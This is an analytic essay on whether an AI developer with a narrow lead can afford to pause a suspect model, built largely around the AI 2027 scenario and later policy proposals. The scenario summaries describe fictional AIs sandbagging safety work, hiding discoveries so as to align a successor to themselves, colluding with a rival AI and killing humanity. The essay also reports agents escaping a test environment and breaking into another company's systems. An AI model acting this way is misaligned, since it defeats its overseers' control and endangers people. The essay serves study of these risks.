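# Narrow Leads and the Cost of Pausing in AI Race Scenarios

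## Why a pause is said to need a lead

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and compete for the lead. Several detailed scenarios of how that competition could end in disaster depend on a single decision. The leading company finds signs that its newest model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims other than those its developers intended. Its nearest rival is a few months behind. The company can pause all work that makes its models more capable until it has found and fixed the fault, or it can treat the signs as inconclusive and try to repair the model while that work continues.

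The best-known version of this argument is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which the safety team at a fictional American company wants to shelve a suspect model while a Chinese rival is two months behind. Real companies describe their own position in much the same terms. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They accept that one laboratory could pause immediately, but think this would achieve much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who the front-runner is.

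### The five premises

The usual conclusion is that only a developer with a comfortable lead can afford to stop. People who draw it tend to leave part of the reasoning unstated. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Fixing the model takes time.
2. The rival does not stop in the meantime.
3. Each month of pause costs the leader about a month of lead.
4. Whoever is ahead when AI becomes vastly superhuman decides what happens afterwards.
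5. The rival winning would be as bad as, or worse than, the risk the leader runs by continuing.

Together, the premises imply that a company should pause only if its lead exceeds the time the fix takes. Let L be the lead in months, F the months the fix takes, and c the months of lead lost per month of pause. After the pause, the leader has L − cF months left, where c is about 1 under premise 3. A company that is six months ahead and needs four months for the fix restarts two months ahead. With a lead of only two months, it would restart two months behind. Using up a lead this way is called spending it.

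Some policy proposals already follow the rule. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to slow down only as much as they can while keeping American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Other proposals would increase L. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends tighter export controls on chips and better protection against theft, partly to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research.

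The rule needs all five premises.

A company needs a lead only if repairing its model would take a substantial amount of time, F, and interrupt its other research. The relevant evidence is how long developers have needed to find and remove bad behaviour in past models, along with researchers' estimates for harder cases. Plans for the problem allow for very different amounts of time. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers leads from two to nine months up to a full decade. Oddly, the harder the fault is to fix, the less often the rule permits a stop, although a harder fault presumably makes it more dangerous to continue. The first four premises do not address that danger, which enters only through the comparison in the fifth.

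If the rival stops too, the size of the lead no longer matters, and the pause can last as long as the fix takes. The record so far suggests that rivals would not stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called for a six-month halt to training runs and gathered tens of thousands of signatures. No laboratory paused. According to a 2026 commentary in Lawfare, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A government can in principle hold its own companies back by law, but this is much harder across a border, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out.

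There is also experimental evidence, though it comes from volunteers playing a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which offered speed and a chance to catch up. That fits the premise, since the rival in the pause decision is by definition behind. But players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so a rival's behaviour may depend partly on the leader's, whereas the premise treats it as fixed. Favaro and Clark similarly expect that their own company, Anthropic, would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

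The estimate that a leader loses a month of lead for each month it pauses assumes that its rival makes all its own progress, but rivals often get some of it by copying. A rival can steal a trained model by taking its weights, the numbers that make it up. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. In a 2026 post on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in export controls, and large-scale distillation. A rival that stays close mainly by copying is called a fast follower. When the leader stops, a fast follower soon runs out of things to copy, so it can catch up but can't easily overtake the leader.

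*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes research notes on what a responsible leading company should do with a lead of one to twelve months. According to the notes, slowing down early is "basically free" if Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms. In that case, c in the arithmetic above falls towards zero. But c could also rise above 1, for instance if the rival's government gave the rival a large new supply of chips during the pause. To estimate c, one would want to know how much of a follower's progress comes from its own work.

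The fourth premise, about who decides the future, relies on the most theory. It starts with the research multiplier, which measures how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. *AI 2027* gives the example of a multiplier of 1.5, at which a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better methods, not growth in computing power, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold in the scenario. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, each generation may raise the multiplier for the next. The resulting burst of rapid, self-reinforcing progress is called an intelligence explosion. A developer that enters it slightly earlier than its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and power to dominate them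 all.

President Trump gave the popular version of this premise in September 2026, when he said that whoever wins AI wins. Without the premise, being overtaken is an ordinary commercial or military setback, painful but recoverable, and hardly worth a serious risk of catastrophe. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that the step from a marginal edge on a frontier model to military domination is more asserted than demonstrated. He asks why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering, and why, if AI becomes powerful enough to override them, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. The second objection is stronger in a pause decision than elsewhere, because the leader already distrusts its model. If that distrust is justified, winning the race may leave the model in charge instead of the company. Testing the premise requires economic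 and military evidence on how fast automated research compounds and how quickly a better model leads to better weapons or factories.

### When being overtaken is worse than continuing

The last premise compares two bad prospects, and a little notation helps to separate what goes into it. Let p be the chance that the leader loses control of its AI if it continues, and q the chance that the rival loses control if it gets there first. Give loss of control a cost of 1 and a safe win for the leader a cost of 0. A world in which the rival wins and keeps control of its AI has a cost of g, somewhere between 0 and 1. Continuing then has an expected cost of p, while being overtaken has an expected cost of q + (1 − q)g. The premise holds when

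q + (1 − q)g ≥ p.

Someone might accept this premise for either of two different reasons. They may think the rival's rule would be terrible, which makes g large. Amodei appeals to something like this when he warns, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), against leaving AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. Or they may think the rival is at least as careless as the leader, so that q is no smaller than p. The premise then holds even if they see nothing wrong with the rival's government and set g at zero. Favaro and Clark give a reason of this second kind when they warn that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

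Suppose instead that the leader's risk is 20% and the rival's is 10%. The premise then fails for anyone who puts g below one ninth, and they should want the leader to stop even though the rival will overtake it. These numbers are invented, but the AI2040 notes discuss the option seriously. The leader would pause, let itself be overtaken, put all its resources into safety research, and give the results to whoever goes on to build the more powerful systems. If the rival uses those results, q falls. According to the notes, however, the rival may well not use them, and chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

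Expert judgement can narrow the estimates of p and q a little, but it cannot settle g, which is mostly a judgement of value. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who find lagging behind a rival unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The risk that seems worth running also depends on what the winner gets. In the game-theory model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Doubts about the fourth premise therefore tend to weaken the fifth as well.

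### Three measures of a lead

The rule counts a lead in months, which is convenient but hides a good deal. There are at least three things one might measure:

- Calendar time: how long the rival will need to reach the point where the leader is now.
- Capability: how much better the leader's models perform, on a test or in real work.
- Compute: how much more computing power the leader has for training, running and experimenting with models.

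Suppose company A's best model scored 80 on a test in January and company B's reached the same score in March. A is two months ahead in calendar time. If scores rise by one point a month, A's lead in capability is about two points, which few customers would notice. If they rise by ten points a month, the lead is about twenty points. Suppose also that B owns twice as many chips, which puts it ahead on compute. If chips are what limits research, B may pass A even if A never pauses.

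Compute also affects how far a pause sets a company back. A company that stops its capability research loses time to its rival but keeps its data centres, which it can use for safety work during the pause. After it restarts, it may make up the lost time if it owns most of the chips, but it probably won't if it has fewer than its rival.

In *AI 2027*, the American company leads on all three measures. By August 2027 the Chinese developer is two months behind, its AIs give a research multiplier of 10 compared with the American company's 25, and it has 10% of the world's compute compared with 20%. Real comparisons are less clear. How many months separate American and Chinese models today is disputed, and the leader can also depend on the type of AI. A podcast page, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), puts the United States ahead in large models that act as agents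 and China ahead in physical AI. Someone worried about cyberattacks and someone worried about robot factories could therefore disagree about which country is leading.

### Pausing, pacing and holding back a release

People also use "slowing down" for several different things, some of which give up more than others. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps separate them. Its two firms each choose a development speed between zero, which is a full pause, and one, which is racing. Pacing here means choosing a speed in between, so that frontier research continues but below its maximum speed.

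Pacing uses up a lead more slowly than a full pause does. If the leader slows to half speed while an equally fast rival continues at full speed, it loses about half a month of lead each month, so a two-month lead lasts four months instead of the two it would last under a full pause. But the models keep improving during that time, so the safety team has to study systems that are still changing. A full pause stops those changes, though it does not remove the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on how far capabilities are ahead of safety, so an AI system that is already too capable for the safety work done so far remains dangerous while its developer waits.

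People who favour pacing mean different things by it. Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, though he says progress will still seem fast. IFP calls the term vague and proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed a threshold would then get incentives to move staff and compute into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. Overall progress could still be much faster than it is now. Stops can also be partial. After its agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

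Holding back a release is different because the company keeps a finished model from the public but continues its research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had still not released Claude Mythos when it disclosed, in April 2026, how good the model was at finding and exploiting security flaws. Such a delay costs revenue but need not reduce the company's research lead. It may even protect that lead, because rivals cannot distil a model without access to its outputs.

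Holding back a model's release does much less about misalignment if the company keeps using the model internally, where a model that may be misaligned can do some of its worst damage by helping to build its successor. Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deployment, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm that sped up could build a larger lead before its rival could respond.

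## The two-month lead in AI 2027

The American company in *AI 2027* is called OpenBrain. In October 2027 its overseers must decide whether to keep using the suspect model, and the story has a separate ending for each choice. *AI 2027* gives figures for almost everything, including the lead, the research multipliers and each side's share of the world's compute, so a reader can check both endings against the rule for when a company should pause.

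### From six months to two

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it at the end of 2025. DeepCent, a Chinese company that stands in for several real ones, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has around 12% of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government then begins merging the country's AI research under DeepCent and sending most new chips to a single site. OpenBrain's own models also speed up its research. In early 2026 it moves 1.5 times as fast as it would without them, and in January 2027 Agent-2, still in training, raises that to three times as fast.

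China closes most of the gap by stealing Agent-2's weights. In February 2027, it uses an insider's administrator access to copy them in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do no serious damage, and after about a month DeepCent is running the stolen model almost as efficiently as the Americans could.

DeepCent doesn't stay level for long. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and by August DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as much compute. It is then two months behind, and its AIs give a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain's had reached in June. New American export restrictions make the gap more likely to widen than to narrow.

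AI 2027's compute shares are based on *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's co-authors. It projected that the two or three largest AI developers would each use 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% in early 2025. Dean called the estimate informed but uncertain. The direction looks right so far, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

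Dean's forecast allows for a second American company with nearly as much compute as OpenBrain, but no such company threatens OpenBrain in the story. In July 2027 its American competitors are only approaching the AI it had in January, so they are about six months behind. Because of the theft, its closest rival is the Chinese company DeepCent, the only competitor that worries the people arguing over the pause.

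### The argument over Agent-4

By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4 and a multiplier of 50. Agent-4's training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty, and it intends to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to OpenBrain. The safety team has two kinds of evidence against it. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to them, as if the model had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also keep finding thoughts of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

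The team wants to shelve Agent-4 while it runs more tests. They would bring back Agent-3 to design a system that humans can understand, even if that system is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives in response. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project now depends on a model that might try to take over. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They also say that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. They consider both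 unlikely. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

Inconclusive evidence is normally a reason to collect more, which is what the safety team is asking to do. It justifies continuing only if collecting more would take too long, so the case for continuing depends heavily on the two-month lead. Yet nobody in these meetings estimates how long the tests and the repair would take, so the committee can't tell whether two months is enough.

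### If OpenBrain continues

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs without correcting the fault. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain is using Agent-5 internally by November.

DeepCent is now three months behind, up from two. OpenBrain uses none of this lead for safety work. China's leader has seen evidence of misalignment from his own researchers and also fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President they see no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

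AI 2027 says December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. During 2028 both countries let their AIs run a rapid military build-up. DeepCent's model is also misaligned, and it reaches a secret understanding with Agent-5. A peace agreement in 2029 replaces both AIs with a joint successor. The two governments believe the successor will serve their citizens, but it serves the two AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

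This result bears on the fifth premise. In this ending, the leader's chance of losing control, p, turns out to be 1. The rival's chance, q, is also 1 if DeepCent would have made the same mistake in the lead. In that case, being overtaken would have been no worse for the Americans than staying ahead. The committee could not have known p or q in October, but it had weak grounds for thinking p was low enough to justify continuing.

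### If OpenBrain slows down

In the other ending, the 6–4 vote goes the other way. OpenBrain continues its research under tighter controls and then with a weaker model, so it does not pause in the strict sense of stopping all capability work.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so that they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside specialists in alignment, the work of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. The researchers isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from earlier weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The versions can't agree on a story, and from their contradictions the researchers learn that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read a neural network's internal workings and has hidden this so that it can align its successor to itself. OpenBrain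 then shuts Agent-4 down.

The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that humans can read. It is still misaligned, but its overseers would notice any substantial plotting. This safer design is much slower, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70.

| Date | Multiplier: OpenBrain / DeepCent | Share of world compute: OpenBrain / DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 25 / 10 | 20% / 10% |
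| October 2027, with Agent-4 | 70 / – | 20% / 10% |
| November 2027, with Safer-1 | 20 / – | 50% / 10% |
| December 2027 | models about equally capable | 50% / 10% |
| February 2028, with Safer-3 | 200 / 150 | 50% / 10% |

OpenBrain loses most of its lead when it changes models. Its multiplier was 10 in June and 25 in August, so it passed 20 between those months. Going back to 20 therefore undoes two to three months of progress, which is at least the whole lead. As a rough check, DeepCent is three months behind in November of the race ending, which puts it near OpenBrain's August multiplier of 25 and slightly above Safer-1. The rule in the first section counts only the time a leader stands still, not the capability it gives up to get a model it can check.

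In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to protect what remains of the lead. He effectively shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five strongest American competitors and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. The United States and China also attack each other's computer systems. The attacks slow OpenBrain less than DeepCent, which is about 25% slower by December and 40% slower by February, partly because it has to take precautions such as checking its data repeatedly for tampering.

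In January OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is readable, aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. A month later, Safer-3 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 200, compared with DeepCent's 150.

Under the rule, OpenBrain should not have slowed down. Its lead was two months and the repair took about three, from October to January, so with c equal to 1 it would end up about a month behind. In the story, it is tied in December and ahead again by February, so something other than the original lead must have made up the difference.

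### What wins the lead back

AI 2027 attributes the two-month lead to compute. By December in the scenario, AIs are doing all the AI research in both countries, so a company with fewer chips can no longer compensate with brilliant human researchers, as the real Chinese company DeepSeek did with one of its models. If two sides have equally good AI researchers, the side with more chips can run more of them and more experiments.

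OpenBrain's recovery through a fivefold compute advantage is in slight tension with the rest of the scenario. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, defends the idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. Compute must therefore matter little enough for research to speed up enormously, but enough for a fivefold advantage to let OpenBrain catch up after slowing down. These can both be true, since better researchers still benefit from more chips. But the speed of OpenBrain's recovery depends on how much progress comes from better researchers and how much from more compute, and the authors describe their multipliers as highly uncertain.

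The lead OpenBrain regains is also small. Its multiplier rose from 10 to 70 between June and October. At that rate, a multiplier one third higher than DeepCent's amounts to a lead of about two and a half weeks. If sabotage slowed DeepCent by a quarter throughout December and January, it would set the company back about two weeks, or somewhat less after allowing for the attacks on OpenBrain. Sabotage alone could account for most of the gap in February. Compute probably did more than sabotage to make up OpenBrain's earlier loss, since OpenBrain's multiplier grew tenfold after Safer-1, while DeepCent's grew perhaps sixfold.

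Suppose the President had not transferred the compute. OpenBrain would still have had twice as much as DeepCent, and that may sound like enough, because DeepCent was moving at half OpenBrain's pace with the same ratio in August. But OpenBrain also had the better model in August and was spending very little of its compute on alignment. An appendix on the repair suggests raising the share of compute that goes to alignment training from 1% to something like 40%. If that applied to OpenBrain's entire budget, the company would have:

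- with the transfer, 30% of the world's compute left for other work, three times DeepCent's total;
- without it, 12%, barely more than DeepCent's 10%.

These calculations are crude, since alignment training may also make a model more useful and DeepCent would spend something on safety too. Still, they suggest that the race would have been roughly even without the transfer. Sabotage or luck would then have decided who was ahead in February, and OpenBrain could easily have been behind.

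The transfer depends on unusual cooperation. The other companies' leaders accept it in return for places in the merged project, without suing or holding out for a high price. According to AI 2027, if they resisted, the result would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". Dean expects Microsoft, Google and Amazon each to own about 18% of the world's AI compute in 2027, so OpenBrain could hardly gain another 30 percentage points without chips that large companies own and use for other things.

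The White House drew up the transfer plan in August, before the safety team found anything wrong with Agent-4. It could have carried out the plan first and slowed down afterwards, with a much larger advantage in compute. OpenBrain could not have done this alone. The slowdown ending is therefore a better guide to how much a government can slow down without losing the lead than to how much a company can. A company deciding without government help would still face something like the original rule.

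### Whether three months is long enough

The repair in the slowdown ending has three main steps:

1. OpenBrain trains Safer-1 so that humans can follow its reasoning.
2. Researchers try different training methods on it and read its reasoning to see which aims it has really adopted.
3. They use what they learn to train Safer-2, which is aligned, and Safer-2 then oversees a more capable successor that humans cannot read as easily.

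AI 2027 accepts that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do this research unaided. In the story it takes about three months because AIs do most of the thinking and all the coding. The arithmetic just about works, since Safer-1 appears around the start of November and Safer-2 in January, and two months of research at 20 times human speed equals a little over three years at human speed.

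That calculation assumes that a multiplier for making models more capable applies equally to making them safe, and AI 2027 itself gives reasons to doubt it. Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at capability research, because it has had much less training in it and because success is harder to recognise. Humans also don't fully trust the AIs, so they have to read the AIs' reports and argue about them. In April, they already needed several days to check one day of Agent-3's work.

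OpenBrain is lucky too. A footnote calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4. After it is caught, its isolated copies contradict one another. The researchers then benefit from its hidden discoveries and even use it to help train Safer-1, assuming they can keep it under control. Much of the repair therefore depends on Agent-4's own work, and a less advanced or more careful Agent-4 would have given the researchers less to work with.

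The danger continues after three months. In April 2028 OpenBrain builds Safer-4, which is far more capable than the best humans in every field. Researchers disagree about whether it is aligned, and AIs wrote most of the tests and the safety case. Some researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain continues. Much the same argument took place in October, but now the lead is shorter, the model is more powerful, and the people who want to continue win. The outcome is good because Safer-4 happens to be aligned.

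The three months are mostly an assumption. The race ending was written first, by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. The slowdown ending starts from the same point but was written to show what would most likely leave humans in control. That almost requires a repair quick enough to beat DeepCent, so the ending isn't independent evidence that a two-month lead is enough. *AI 2027* openly acknowledges that the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending and considers the race ending the only realistic one of the two.

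### Who wins in the two endings

A lead of a few months doesn't let the United States dominate China outright in either ending of AI 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain is three months ahead in November 2027, yet in 2029 both countries still have arsenals strong enough to make a peace deal worth negotiating. In the slowdown ending, both sides are building robot armies in mid-2028, and the Americans again negotiate.

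In the slowdown ending, China's own AI brings down its government. DeepCent suspects in January 2028 that its model is misaligned, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses a quick fix that doesn't work. In July the model secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4, the American AI, gets the larger share of the deal, including rights to most of the resources in space, because the United States is stronger. The Chinese AI later sabotages its government's attempts to suppress protests, and the government falls in a bloodless coup around 2030. The American lead improves the terms, but Americans benefit from the deal only because their AI is aligned. This weakens the fourth premise, that whoever is ahead when AI becomes vastly superhuman decides what happens next.

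The scenario also gives some reason to doubt the premise that the rival won't stop. China seeks an arms control treaty in August 2027, before the endings diverge, but the Americans show little interest because they would rather extend their lead. In the race ending, China asks for a pause in November, and in the slowdown ending it asks for a mutual slowdown in December. The November request fails because the President thinks he is winning. In December, neither government wants to appear to be giving in, and neither trusts the technical means of checking the other's compliance. DeepCent keeps going throughout, but its government might have stopped it if the Americans had agreed to stop too.

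### Neither ending is a plan

*AI 2027* presents both endings as forecasts, not as recommendations. It rejects many of the choices people make in each, although it considers slowing down in October 2027 better than racing. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe in a podcast as the team's view of what should happen instead.

Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the lead. Harms objected that it was "very wrong" to imagine one American front-runner with its competitors three or more months behind. Harms argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and would stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal secrets. He expected competing models to be less than two months behind the leader's in January 2027, with no clear front-runner by August. He also thought that China might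 be level or even ahead by then, thanks to better algorithms, despite its shortage of chips.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote that over the previous six months he had come to see the race as closer than he had realised. He took this as evidence against the scenario's depiction of a single front-runner, which he still thought was a reasonable guess. Even if the companies were level for now, he expected one of them to lead by a couple of months again within a few years.

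If Harms is right, the committee should worry about an American company a few weeks behind OpenBrain rather than DeepCent, which is two months behind, because the American company would overtake OpenBrain first. That company's leaders would also have less reason to sell their compute to OpenBrain, since they could expect to win by keeping it.

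## Lead sizes in other scenarios and in tabletop exercises

In *AI 2027*, the two-month lead is the main argument against stopping. Other writers ask how large a lead would make stopping acceptable. Their answers range from two years to no lead at all, and they would use the time for different purposes.

### Two years or two months

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made an early case for building a lead so that some of it could be used for safety work. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought China could compete to build it, partly by stealing model weights and algorithms from American laboratories.

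He therefore wanted the United States to have a healthy lead, and thought the difference between two years and two months could easily decide the outcome. With a two-month lead, Americans would have no margin for safety and would race through their own intelligence explosion out of fear of China's, whereas a two-year lead would let them use part of it for extra alignment work when they most needed it. *AI 2027*, published ten months later, gives OpenBrain a two-month lead.

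The race was the part of Aschenbrenner's essay that caught on in Washington. People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended such a project. Policymakers can easily adopt the first half of Aschenbrenner's plan, getting ahead, without committing to the second, slowing down once they are ahead.

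### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a target of a 12-to-24-month American lead over China by 2028. When it came out in May 2026, the paper put American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It proposes widening the gap by stopping chip smuggling, closing Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and preventing distillation of American models. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

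In Anthropic's good scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI, fix weaknesses in their computer systems and bargain with Beijing. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", so no one is using it up by pausing.

Anthropic claims that a comfortable lead removes a reason to be careless. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects companies in a race that close to release models sooner and test them less, and governments to avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but having less reason to hurry doesn't mean a company will decide to stop.

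Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse by customers, so they are weak evidence that q, the chance that the rival loses control of its AI, is higher. A developer can be lax about misuse and still notice that a model is plotting, or be strict about misuse and fail to notice.

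Two other points complicate using the paper to support the rule. Anthropic expects a continuing contest in which faster adoption could make up for weaker models, rather than a race that one side wins for good. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that whoever is ahead at one critical moment decides the future. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from much of what it recommends, since Chinese laboratories compete with it and copy its models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that companies with long leads are more careful.

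### Why the AI 2027 team moved to a joint slowdown

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project now recommends giving up most of the lead. In Plan A, the scenario described in its July 2026 report *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies publish their research methods, other developers catch up, and the two governments raise the permitted level of capability together.

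The change began with *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), in which the team announced that its next scenario would say what the American government should do. *AI 2027* was a forecast, so its slowdown ending only had to be possible. The new scenario would also test a policy, by trying to tell a plausible story in which it makes the world better and seeing where that becomes difficult. A pause by one side does poorly on this test, because in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* it needs a quick repair, a huge transfer of compute and a good deal of luck.

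Kokotajlo's doubts are strongest about the repair. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, he said that the work would probably take more than a year rather than a few months. He expects developers to have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart training with a different design. If he is right, even Anthropic's 12 to 24 months or Aschenbrenner's two years might run out before the work was finished.

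A joint slowdown also answers the objection that defeats the safety team in *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes a government that can see events getting out of control, but whose analysts keep insisting that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage. That argument no longer applies if China slows down too.

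Aschenbrenner and Anthropic worry that the wrong country might be ahead. Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control all the most capable AIs, whichever country those leaders are from. A large lead makes that more likely. Plan A therefore aims to let others catch up, while most other proposals treat this as a drawback they accept for the sake of safety.

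Plan A still relies on one sort of lead. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, leaving 1.5% for a possible secret project. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In the notation of the first section, the agreement makes L more than 120 months, because the only rival still racing has very little compute. That is roughly the time the team wants for alignment research. The team could be wrong about both numbers, but an error in either direction matters much less when the margin is years rather than weeks.

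America's lead also gives China a reason to sign. Alexander thinks Chinese leaders might accept an enforced tie because they are losing. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog described this as the United States giving up some of its lead so that the world has several years for alignment research. Anthropic also thinks talks with China are most promising when the American advantage is large, but it wants to keep that advantage afterwards.

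Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this is where the plan fails. A shared fear of losing control doesn't settle which country should be ahead afterwards. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but Washington would be least willing to concede them. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment.

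The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. He told Axios, in *First look*, that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even though the audience would probably not listen.

*AI 2040* also sketches alternatives, which the Japanese company Timewell lists in a summary. Plan B is to sabotage China, Plan C to use up some of the lead on safety, Plan D to race at full speed and Plan S to halt indefinitely. Under Plan C, the United States pauses for a few months during the intelligence explosion, with no agreement and no sabotage. The rule in the first section was meant to govern this plan, which the team has kept as a fallback.

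| Work | Lead over China | What the lead is for | If the lead is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | About 2 years wanted; 2 months too little | Extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion | The United States races without stopping |
| *AI 2027* | 2 months in October 2027 | Keeping ahead of DeepCent; OpenBrain spends it in one ending | DeepCent overtakes, or the government must help OpenBrain catch up |
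| Anthropic | 12–24 months wanted by 2028 | Setting rules, cyber defence, bargaining with China | Hastier releases, weaker regulation, more Chinese influence |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | None kept between the two countries | Bringing China into a joint slowdown | The slowdown can continue, provided both sides can verify it |

The first three rows are only partly comparable because Aschenbrenner and Anthropic describe leads they would like, while *AI 2027* forecasts one. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also discuss a country's lead, but OpenBrain's leaders have to consider their company's lead.

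### What happened in the games

In a written scenario, one team decides what every actor does. Tabletop exercises partly avoid this by having different people play the governments and companies and choose their moves, while a facilitator works out the consequences.

Kokotajlo's team ran roughly 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, so the scenario reflects their results and can't count as separate evidence. A participant in two of the team's later games reported opposite outcomes. In the first, which resembled Plan A, an unusually competent and worried American president led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was competent and worried, the Americans behaved as players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games are weak evidence, but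 they fit the idea that a pause is easier to arrange for the country in the lead.

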